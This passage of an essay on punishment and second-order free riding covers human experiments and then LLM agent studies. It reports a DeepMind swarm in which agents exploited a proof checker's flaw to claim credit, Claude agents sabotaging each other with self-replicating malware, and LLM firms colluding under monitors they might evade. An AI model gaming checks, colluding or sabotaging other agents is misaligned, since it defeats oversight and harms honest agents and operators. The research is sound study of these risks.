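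In both experiments, groups under the rules that raised contributions most earned no more than groups that contributed less, partly because members kept paying into the fund after everyone had started to contribute. The most money was left over where non-payers faced punishment, so an official who could keep it would have a reason to prefer such a rule even if it did not help the group.

### When one person controls the fund

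*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier experiment with groups of five followers and a leader. Each follower could contribute 100 tokens to a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided among the followers. Each follower could then give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could spend these on punishing any follower, at a rate of two for one, and keep whatever was left. In a comparison version, the experimenters gave the leader tokens instead of the followers doing so.

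Leaders who depended on their followers for money punished free riders more. In 8 of their 27 groups, average contributions over the 15 rounds exceeded 80 percent, while none of the 18 comparison groups reached this level. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two types of group, because groups with paid leaders tended to do either very well or badly.

The leaders' choices help explain this split. Ten leaders punished both free riders and followers who gave them nothing. Their groups contributed the most, and their followers earned more than those under other leaders. Seven leaders punished free riders but never followers who contributed to the group and gave the leader nothing, and these leaders soon had little money to punish with. Five punished followers who gave them nothing but spared free riders who paid them.

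These five leaders ran something close to a protection racket. They earned 42.8 tokens a round more than their average follower, while the gap was 5.2 for leaders who punished both kinds of offence. They did not earn significantly less than the ten more useful leaders, so self-interest alone would not have given them a reason to change. There were few leaders of each type, and they were not randomly assigned to types, so the differences in contributions may partly reflect the followers each leader happened to have.

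Followers in this experiment could not replace a bad leader, which most real groups would want to do. Elections may also make people readier to accept an official's penalties. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) ran a public goods game with Ugandan farmers in which one person could punish the others. The farmers contributed more when they had elected this person than when he or she was chosen by lottery. Some of the farmers knew one another, and Ozono and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why these officials punished effectively without payment from their followers.

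The election result fits Strimling and Eriksson's surveys, in which people objected less to a penalty when the group had decided on it. An official whose authority members dispute may face the same resentment as someone who punishes on his own initiative. Even an official with money and authority may decline to act, as the EU's ministers did when they put the procedures against France and Germany on hold.

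### Monitors and small first penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how such problems work out over decades and centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries that local users had managed themselves, some successfully and others not. Many people had expected shared resources to collapse unless a government or a private owner took charge, which is why *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* calls her work groundbreaking. She won a Nobel Prize for it in 2009.

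In the cases that lasted, the people who watched for violations were either users themselves or officials who answered to the users. This arrangement often made watching easy or even profitable. On an irrigation canal where farmers take turns, the next farmer in line is already waiting at the gate and will notice if the current one takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined villagers for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. This gave him a reason to act but also to fine too often, so it mattered that the villagers had power over him. Guala (2010) similarly argues from the history of commons that the institutions people develop for themselves typically remove the burden of punishing.

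Ostrom also found that penalties were graduated. A first offender usually paid little, sometimes a token amount, and the penalty rose with the seriousness of the offence and each repetition. The worst offenders could lose their right to use the resource.

A small first fine might seem too weak to deter anyone. Suppose the four-member group charges 3 tokens for a first violation, 15 for a second and 30 for a third. Since each violation gains 12 tokens, a member is 9 tokens ahead after one violation, 6 ahead after two and 12 behind after three. The group in effect lets each member get away with a violation or two, which is a poor policy if everyone is looking for ways to gain by cheating.

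A small first fine that rises with repeat violations is better if most violations are mistakes or result from a bad year. If the monitor wrongly accuses an honest member in 5 percent of rounds, she can expect one false accusation in 20 rounds, which costs her 3 tokens instead of 15. She is more likely to stay on good terms with the group, and the monitor is less likely to start a quarrel by reporting her. But the record of violations should lapse after a while, or an honest member will eventually pay the higher fines through bad luck.

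Ostrom thought that small penalties also reassure the other users. Many people will keep to a rule as long as they believe that most others do, and even a token fine shows them that someone notices cheating. An outsider who sees a herdsman pay almost nothing for an extra cow can't tell from the fine alone whether the village enforces its rules. He would also have to ask whether anyone wrote the offence down and what the herdsman would pay the next time.

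## What artificial agents do when they can punish

The herders and farmers Ostrom studied already had ideas about fairness and could get angry with a cheat, whereas software agents have only what their training and instructions give them. Researchers have tested two kinds of agent in situations where agents could punish one another: those that learn by trial and error in a simulated world, and language models that read a description of the situation and write what they will do.

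### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually repeats those that earn it more reward. An agent rewarded only for its own score tends to learn not to pay for punishment. If four such agents play the four-member game, they act at random at first, so they punish contributors as often as free riders, and their targets cannot learn that contributing would spare them. Each time an agent spends 5 tokens on punishment, its score drops at once, and it gains only if a free rider later contributes more. By the time free riders could have learned to do that, the others have stopped punishing. The agents can therefore end up without punishment even in a lasting group where, on Roberts's assumptions, punishment would have repaid its cost.

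In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents an extra reward for punishing in line with their group. Each agent could see every sanction in the group and used this record to learn which behaviour the group approved or disapproved of. Shared norms then emerged. The extra reward plays the same role as conformity in Henrich and Boyd's model, and neither guarantees that the norm is useful.

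In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022), agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison worked slowly, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them further by giving them more violations to practise punishing. The designers gave agents points for punishing taboo-breakers, which removed the second-order free-rider problem from the start.

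### A choice between two groups

A language model doesn't need to be taught what punishment is, because its training text contains many examples. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people in 2006. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which had the usual multiplier of 1.6.

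Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment removed 3. Agents saw what everyone had done, but they could not talk and their labels changed every round. They received the rules in their prompts and had to give a decision with a reason, but the prompts did not include a goal.

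The researchers compared traditional models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Share of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
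| *Traditional models* | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
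| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The traditional models contributed more than the reasoning models, and their contributions generally rose or stayed high. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions fell to nothing, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and free riding, and o3-mini at lower effort gave about 10 tokens each round. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and those for the other models from five.

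Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people had punished more than they rewarded. It takes more tokens to make contributing worthwhile through reward than through punishment. With all seven agents in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets only 4.6 back and loses 15.4. The others could make up for this with 15.4 tokens of rewards, or they could spend 5.1 tokens on punishment to take 15.4 from a free rider. Rewards would also have to go to every contributor in every round, as Oliver pointed out about selective incentives in general.

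The Llama agents cooperated with little punishment, but they had no free riders to punish. Because all seven agents ran the same model, the experiment does not show how they would have responded to a different kind of agent that kept free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understood deterrence.

Each model's average earnings can be used to estimate roughly how much it punished. If nobody contributed or punished, each agent would have 40 tokens a round, including the 20 for sanctions. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and each token spent on punishment reduces the total by 4 in all. By this estimate, GPT-4o agents almost never punished, Llama agents spent about 1.1 tokens a round on punishment, and o3-mini agents at high effort spent about 2.6. The o3-mini agents averaged 37 tokens a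 round, 3 fewer than if none of them had contributed or punished.

The reasons the agents gave fit their behaviour. Agents whose groups became more cooperative argued for cooperation far more often than the o1-mini agents, which more often appealed to game theory or to the advantage of taking a share of what others contributed. One o1-mini agent that had chosen the group without sanctions wrote that this group had no means of encouraging cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. However, the reason an agent writes may not be what produced its choice, and the researchers used another language model to sort the reasons into types.

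The contrast between Llama and o1-mini held under different payoffs and when the prompt was written as a story. Li and Shirado (2025) also found more free riding among reasoning models. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2025, and developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### Punishment that lowers contributions

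Agents in that experiment chose whether to be in a group with sanctions, so it does not isolate the effect of being able to punish. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the same models with and without punishment. Groups of four played ten rounds with the usual 20 tokens, return of 0.4 and punishment rate of three for one. Anyone can download the twelve models and run them on a single consumer graphics card.

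In four of the nine models that allowed a statistical comparison, the option to punish lowered contributions in the final round, by as much as 10.6 of the 20 tokens. The typical model's agents bought punishment in almost every run and spent about 2.5 points each per round, so the problem was not unwillingness to pay. Contributions fell furthest in the models whose agents spent most on punishment. Heavy punishment may have discouraged contributing, but low contributions may also have attracted punishment, and the correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

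Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought any punishment, and their contributions were the same with and without it. In the game without punishment, Qwen3-8B agents contributed all 20 tokens in the first and last rounds, and Qwen3-14B agents contributed 10. Apparently nobody in these groups contributed less than the others, so there was no free rider to punish, and the lack of punishment does not show that the agents were second-order free riders.

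Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, used six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, in a game with the same basic numbers. The last column of this table gives the number of additional punishment points an agent received for each additional token it contributed:

| Size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
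|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At every model size, agents contributed slightly less when they could punish. At three sizes, they punished high contributors more than low ones. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that contributed 10 tokens more than another received about 6 more punishment points, and so lost about 18 tokens on top of the 6 it lost by contributing. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. The pattern varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt, and Teo treats it as a secondary finding that needs replication.

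Teo found no sign that the agents were taking revenge, since those that were punished more in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Two of the models punished the highest contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

The prompts may explain the lack of revenge. The request to punish, as Teo reproduces it, lists each member's contribution in the current round and the cost of punishing. It does not mention earlier rounds, earlier punishments or later rounds. An agent that saw nothing else could not take revenge, and had no reason to think that a free rider would contribute later if punished.

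The program that read the agents' replies also recorded zero punishment whenever it could not parse one. Teo therefore treats the reported amounts as a minimum, and the missing punishments could also have hidden some retaliation. Anyone who counts non-punishment among language models has to check for this, because a badly formatted reply and a decision not to punish the free rider are both recorded as zero.

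### Punishment that raises contributions

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, got the opposite result with eight newer models, including GLM-5.3, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-6-Luna. They tested whether language models reproduce the effects found in 30 well-known experiments on groups. They gave each agent a personality profile, age and education level from a survey of real people. In the public goods game, groups of four played five rounds, with or without punishment.

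Each model played with five different sets of profiles, which gave 40 comparisons. Punishment raised the final contribution in 90 percent of them and made no difference in the other 10 percent. The average gain was about 35 percent of an agent's tokens, which is large but only about half the gain in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups.

In one example, these were the average contributions, as a share of the agents' tokens:

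| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 46% | 29% | 19% | 9% | 0% |
| With punishment | 49% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

The agents punished at the start and did not need to punish again. Someone who counted punishments only in the later rounds would have found none, although the earlier punishment was probably still keeping contributions up.

The same models did less well on other tasks. The option to reward contributors raised contributions in 73 percent of the runs and lowered them in 25 percent. In another task, people had cooperated more when they could choose whether to join a shared project, but the agents cooperated less in 90 percent of the runs.

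*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) uses language models to simulate Boyd and Richerson's model, in which members also punish non-punishers. The agents played a diner's dilemma, where friends split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order something expensive. Cooperation spread when the agents could punish, much as the mathematical model predicts. But the researchers had given the agents strategies taken from that model. The simulation shows that language models can follow a rule to punish non-punishers when assigned it, but it doesn't show whether they would adopt such a rule unprompted.

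### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the agents behaved differently when they could not punish. In Zheng and colleagues' example, contributions fell to nothing, much as they do among people, so punishment had free riders to deter. Ten of the eleven models that Bin Tareaf could assess still contributed about half their tokens or more in the last round, and some contributed nearly all. Punishment can hardly raise contributions that are already near the maximum. This explains why it sometimes made no difference, but not why it made things worse.

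The choice of target can explain that. Punishing contributors, as happened with three of Teo's models, makes contributing less attractive. Punishment that is too erratic for its targets to tell what it is for has the same effect.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. The largest models in Teo's and Bin Tareaf's experiments had 32 billion parameters. Two of the eight models that Zheng and colleagues tested were about as large, with 27 and 35 billion, and punishment raised contributions on average in both. These two models are newer, though, and better training may have helped.

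Small changes in wording can also matter more than the option to punish. In Teo's experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's agents contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points", although the payoffs were identical. The option to punish had changed their contribution by only 2.2 tokens. In one of Bin Tareaf's other games, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the general instructions to GLM-5.3 without changing their meaning, its overall score on the 30 tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. A score of 1 means that every effect goes in the same direction as among people, and −1 means that every effect is reversed.

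The experiments differ in their models, prompts, length and profiles, so nobody can yet say how much each affects the results. Someone could start to test this by running Zheng and colleagues' models with Teo's prompts, and Teo's models with theirs.

### Simulated people and working agents

Bin Tareaf, Teo, and Zheng and colleagues all ask whether language models can stand in for human participants, which is a different question from how agents will behave at work. Qwen3-8B contributes everything from the first round. This makes it a poor imitation of a person, but it would be welcome in an agent that shares a computing budget with others. A model that imitated people faithfully would also free ride and feud as they do.

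A model may know how people behave and still act differently. When Zheng and colleagues asked GLM-5.3 to predict the effects in the 30 experiments, it got the direction right 92 percent of the time. When agents running the same model acted out the experiments, the effect went in the right direction 66 percent of the time. Reminding the agents of the model's own predictions did not improve this significantly. The models' predictions in the NormReact study therefore may not show how those models would act.

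The tokens in these games are also worth nothing to the agent outside the game. A working agent has a task to finish, and punishing another agent may take time or computing power it needs for that. It may be rewarded only for its own results, or instructed to obey an operator who has never mentioned punishment. Behaviour in an anonymous game with seven copies of the same model is weak evidence of what an agent would do under these conditions.

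### A hundred agents and an unread complaint box

In a case from Google DeepMind that comes closer to real work, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They posted the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that the agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

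After about an hour, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker, which let it submit worthless proofs. The false proofs went into the library, other agents copied the trick, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems counted as solved. The researchers divided the agents into four groups:

| Group | Number of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
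| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Refused at first, then used it too |
| Objectors | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Went on working on real proofs |

One objector, prover-beta, checked the library, warned three other agents in private messages, asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats and stopped proving theorems until someone restored order. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw without using it, posted a public warning, filed a report and left. A third, prover-phi, guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' honesty, and demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs to the checker.

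None of this stopped the cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents sent their complaints through a channel that supposedly led to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. The agents also could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

The unaware agents fared worst. Each problem closed permanently once the system accepted a proof, so the problems they were working on kept disappearing. In a forum post, *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian quotes a passage from the paper describing how these agents eventually looked for new problems, found none, and either kept checking in an endless loop or left.

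### Why nobody punished the cheats

The 62 unaware agents did not punish anyone because they did not know that anyone had broken the rule, so their silence does not indicate tolerance or free riding. The evidence was in a library they could all read, but checking other agents' proofs takes effort, and they were busy with their own.

The 24 objectors knew about the cheating and wanted someone to act. They gave up time they could have spent on proofs, so they were not second-order free riders. They lacked the power to punish. This obstacle rarely arises in the public goods game, where the experimenter gives every member the means to punish. Prover-beta's boycott shows how little the agents could do without that power. It withdrew its own work, like a contributor who holds back her tokens in a game without punishment. This did the cheats no harm and left them with one fewer competitor.

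The five converts had refused to cheat until they saw other agents do it and get credit. One wrote that the threat in its instructions now looked like a bluff. Others had lost problem after problem to agents that cheated. The five behaved like Fischbacher and Gächter's conditional cooperators, who stop contributing when others don't contribute. The organisers did not know about the violation, but an agent watching the library could not tell whether they had left a complaint unread or deliberately waived the rule.

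At least two of the agents that joined in the cheating also reported the flaw and suggested a fix. This is close to what Heckathorn called hypocritical cooperation. Such an agent might well prefer a contest in which nobody could cheat but still be unwilling to lose the current one.

The count contains no group of agents that noticed the cheating, stayed honest and said nothing. Such people are common in human studies, and they made up most of the passengers who saw an actor drop litter in Athens. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 (63 percent) objected. But objecting took only a few messages, and the cheats could not retaliate. The researchers may also have counted some fairly quiet agents as objectors. It is unknown whether as many would have acted if penalising a cheat had meant losing some of their own credit.

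The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But all the agents ran the same model, and at least one suspected a test, which may have encouraged it to protest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a different case, a swarm of misbehaving agents in which there is no evidence that any tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that the agents were already misbehaving somewhat themselves, and that the others' example helped them justify it. In DeepMind's run, by contrast, most of the agents were still working honestly when the cheating began.

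## Designing enforcement among artificial agents

The 24 objectors in DeepMind's run wanted to stop the cheating but had no means of doing so. Whoever sets up a group of agents can give them the means. A designer can also choose what each agent sees, what it can do to the others and what happens without any agent's decision, which is much harder in a village or among governments. Each reason for not punishing therefore suggests a change in the design, but each change brings a new problem:

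| Why nobody punishes | Possible design | Where the evidence comes from | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the violation | A program monitors shared records | Tests on agents | Agents can stay just inside the limits |
| One agent would bear the cost | Mediators, contracts or cutting links | Tests on agents | Extra steps can put honest agents off |
| Each agent waits for another | A rule assigns the task | Mostly human groups and theory | Violations pass if the assigned agent fails |
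| The group cancels the penalty afterwards | Fixed grounds for waivers | Mostly human groups and theory | Penalties can hit innocent agents |
| Punishers fear retaliation | A program imposes the penalty, or nobody learns who did | Human groups and a few tests on agents | Nobody answers for an unfair penalty |
| Agents doubt their right to punish | Written rules or elected officials | Human groups and a few tests on agents | Bad rules and officials can be hard to replace |

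### Automatic penalties

An agent busy with its own task has little reason to search shared records for other agents' violations, but a program can do this instead. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of two goods to produce. Prices fall as total output rises, so the firms can keep prices high if each leaves one of the goods largely to the other. In an earlier study, language models learned to divide the market this way without communicating.

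Some pairs of firms faced no restrictions, and others had a ban on collusion in their prompts. A third set operated under a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. One program calculated how concentrated each market was and how specialised each firm was. If these figures exceeded fixed limits, another program warned the firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and finally suspended it. Because a program imposed the penalties, no agent had to decide whether to punish another, or pay for doing so.

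Each regime had 90 runs. Market division reached the most severe of five levels in 50 percent of the runs without restrictions, 44.4 percent of those with the written ban and 5.6 percent of those with automatic penalties. The penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took no action in only 9 of the 90 runs, so the penalties did not work by threat alone.

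The study's main weakness is that it measured collusion with the same figures that triggered the fines. Firms could learn to stay just inside the limits without competing much harder. For example, relief from a fine requires a concentration index of 0.65 or lower. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so one firm can hold 77 percent of a market and still meet this condition.

Better monitoring also makes smaller penalties possible. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it at least equals the gain from breaking the rule. In the four-member game, if a monitor caught one violation in four, the penalty would have to be 48 tokens, more than the 44 the free rider has. If it caught nine in ten, a little over 13 would be enough.

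### Mediators and contracts

Some designs make cheating impossible or unprofitable, so that nobody has to punish it. A mediator is a neutral program that acts for the agents that delegate their decision to it. In the four-member game, each member could hand it their 20 tokens. If all four did so, the mediator would put all the tokens into the pot; otherwise it would return them. A member who stayed out would get 20 instead of 32, because there would be no contributions to exploit. But a single faulty agent that never handed over its tokens would stop the other three from cooperating. If the mediator put in the tokens of those three anyway, the one who stayed out would get 44, as before.

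Members could instead sign a contract under which anyone who keeps his 20 tokens pays 5 to each of the others. A member who kept his tokens would then gain 12 and pay 15, whatever the others did. This is the same payment as in the discussion of renegotiation, except that the members agree to it in advance and a program collects it.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared both devices with two arrangements in which agents can only respond to past behaviour. Six language models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Under repetition, they kept meeting the same players. Under reputation, they met new players each round and saw what these players had recently done. In the table, 0 percent is what the agents earn if they all defect and 100 percent is what they earn if they all cooperate:

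| Arrangement | Average result | Result after more successful models replace the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's partners too | 23% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection is also stable. The large differences between the arrangements therefore reflect how the models used them. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more gradually took over the population. Self-interest weakened cooperation when the agents had no mechanism and strengthened it when they had one that worked.

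The result for reputation weakens the hope that agents will police second-order free riders. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's strategies require an agent to tell a justified refusal to cooperate from a selfish one, and the fuller records should make that easier. But the models did slightly worse with them. The difference is no larger than the uncertainty in the figures, so there is no sign that the extra information helped. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

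### Eight arrangements in one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider range of arrangements in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. Each agent bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and the agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing.

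Their prompts said that they owed the others no loyalty and should maximise their own total. The market ran for 200 rounds, and after every 50 rounds Ng and Shen added agents programmed always to cheat, 16 in all. These are the points earned by the average honest agent:

| Arrangement | What happens about cheating | First 50 rounds (no programmed cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A program carries out the trade for agents that delegate it | 359 | 1,556 |
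| Cutting links | Agents drop neighbours and ask for new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic penalties | A program warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Agents can warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays 6 points | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An agent pays 1 point to bring a case | 206 | 852 |
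| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 point to remove 3 | 189 | 685 |

The mediator did best, and the agents used it for 58 percent of their trades. It was free, and an agent that intended to deliver gave up nothing by delegating. With ordinary peer punishment (costly sanctions), the agents earned 43 percent less than with talk alone.

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of sanctions to second-order free riding, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. If every agent had left the sanctions to others, no one would have lost points through them, and the market should have done about as well as with talk only. But agents were already 41 percent behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats had arrived. A sanction destroys four points for every point spent on it, so agents may have used sanctions too often or against the wrong targets. This is a guess, because Ng and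 Shen don't report how many sanctions agents used.

The result for complaints is also odd. A victim paid 1 point to complain, received 3 if she won, and paid a further 2 as a fine if her complaint was invalid, so she could expect to gain if her chance of winning was above 60 percent. The adjudicator checked each complaint against a public record of trades, so a truthful victim had little to fear. Ng and Shen nevertheless say that the fee and the risk of a fine put agents off complaining.

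Contracts did best in *CoopEval* but worse than talk alone in this market, perhaps because they took more work here. Tewolde's agents voted on one contract for the whole game, whereas a trader had to propose, review and sign a new one for each deal. An arrangement that deters cheating can still fail if it makes honest trade too cumbersome. Of the 4,817 contracts proposed in the market, other agents rejected 723 and left 725 unanswered, and signatories broke 21 percent of those that fell due.

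These results come from one run per arrangement with one model. The difference between the mediator and costly sanctions is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the arrangements in the middle could easily change in a second run.

### Cutting links to defectors

Cutting links came second in the market. Like refusing to help a free rider, it protects the agent that does it, so agents have no reason to leave it to others.

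Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet around this idea. After each encounter, an agent describes the other in words, gives it a score from −1 to 1 and decides whether to stay connected. It can also gossip to other agents, which then revise their own opinions and may cut their links too. Cooperation collapsed without RepuNet in all three situations Ren and colleagues studied. When the system was in place, cooperative agents formed close clusters and shut out those that exploited others. Ng and Shen summarise the improvement as a rise in the cooperation rate from 0.19 to 0.85.

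Unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on praise rather than complaints. A cheat may therefore find new victims who have heard nothing bad about it. Gossip can also isolate an honest agent after one misunderstanding, and an agent without links cannot show that it is trustworthy. A designer could let links reopen after a set time, or let an isolated agent make small trades that would do little harm if it cheated.

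Cutting links works best where agents deal in pairs. In the four-member game, if a contributor refuses to speak to the free rider, he still receives 0.4 tokens for every token she puts in the pot. To stop this, the group would have to exclude him from the pot, and somebody would again have to decide to do that.

### Assigning the punisher's task

If a group of agents does need to punish, copies of the same model face an awkward version of the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that three identical agents have contributed their 20 tokens and a fourth agent has kept its own. As before, spending 5 tokens on punishment once is enough to make the free rider contribute again, which is worth 8 tokens to each of the others. The three have the same instructions and see the same information. If nothing in their decision is random, they all punish or all abstain:

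| What the three agents do | Tokens spent on punishment | Net gain of each agent | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All punish | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| One assigned agent punishes | 5 | 3 for the punisher, 8 for each of the others | 19 |

If all three punish, they remove 45 tokens from an agent that has only 44, when 15 would have been enough. A rule can prevent this by assigning the duty to punish according to something that differs between agents, such as their numbers. For example, agent 1 has the duty in round 1, agent 2 in round 2 and so on, and the next agent takes over if the one on duty is the violator. If each of the three punishes once over three violations, it gains 24 tokens and spends 5, whereas it would spend 15 for the same gain if all three punished every time.

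Copies of a model seldom behave identically in practice, because their output is partly random and each agent has a different history. DeepMind's 100 copies reacted to the cheating in several ways. But even partial similarity can let more violations pass. Three agents that each abstain 79 percent of the time let 49 percent of violations pass if they act independently, and 79 percent if they always make the same choice.

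A violator that knows the rota can wait until an accomplice is on duty, so it may be better to draw the punisher by lot after the violation. The group also needs a substitute in case the chosen agent crashes or refuses. If the substitute runs the same model, the same bad excuse may persuade both agents. For similar reasons, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that an agent's monitor always be a different model, ideally from a different family.

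Nobody seems to have tested a rota of this kind against simultaneous decisions, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and on human experiments in which a single designated punisher wasted less. The closest test on agents is *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which made one member of each group of five the manager. Only the manager could see individual contributions and spend tokens on punishments and rewards. The manager was either permanent, elected every five rounds, or rotated every round.

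Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 percent of their decisions when they had no manager and could not talk, and in 100 percent when they had a manager and could talk. Most of this gain came from talking, which raised the figure to 95 percent even without a manager. Permanent managers did best and rotating ones worst, perhaps partly because rotation gives every free rider a turn as manager.

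Groups that mixed different models allow a cleaner comparison, because members could talk both with and without an elected manager. With a manager, members contributed in 99 to 100 percent of their decisions. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and almost the same in the sixth. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, and each version had only five trials.

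### Retaliation and the right to punish

Teo found no revenge among agents that could only take tokens from one another, but agents doing real work may have more dangerous tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. None of them was punishing a rule-breaker, but agents that respond to interference this way could also retaliate against a deserved penalty and start a feud.

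One way to prevent retaliation against punishers is to let only a program impose penalties and give agents no other way to harm each other. Hiding the punisher's identity is a weaker protection and has drawbacks. Seyedin and colleagues compared penalties that everyone could see with anonymous ones. Agents announced what they would contribute, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 agents never broke their word when penalties were public. When penalties were anonymous, they broke it 2.4, 2.0 and 4.3 percent of the time, respectively. DeepSeek V3 agents kept their word under both conditions, and Qwen agents broke it about a fifth of the time in both.

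These changes are small, and anonymity may not have caused them. The agents that lost tokens learned neither who had punished them nor why. A system could hide the punisher's name and still publish the reason, which would let the target improve and the others check whether the penalty was fair. Kamei and Putterman's human groups did best when everyone could see who had punished whom, so a group with a stable membership may not need anonymity.

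People object less to a punisher whom the group has authorised, and a designer can write that authorisation into the agents' instructions. It is unclear whether agents need authorisation for the same reason, since the models in Rai's study expected more punishment from strangers than people expected. Agents can at least agree on an authority. In most versions of Tewolde's games, every agent approved of at least one proposed mediator or contract 70 to 90 percent of the time.

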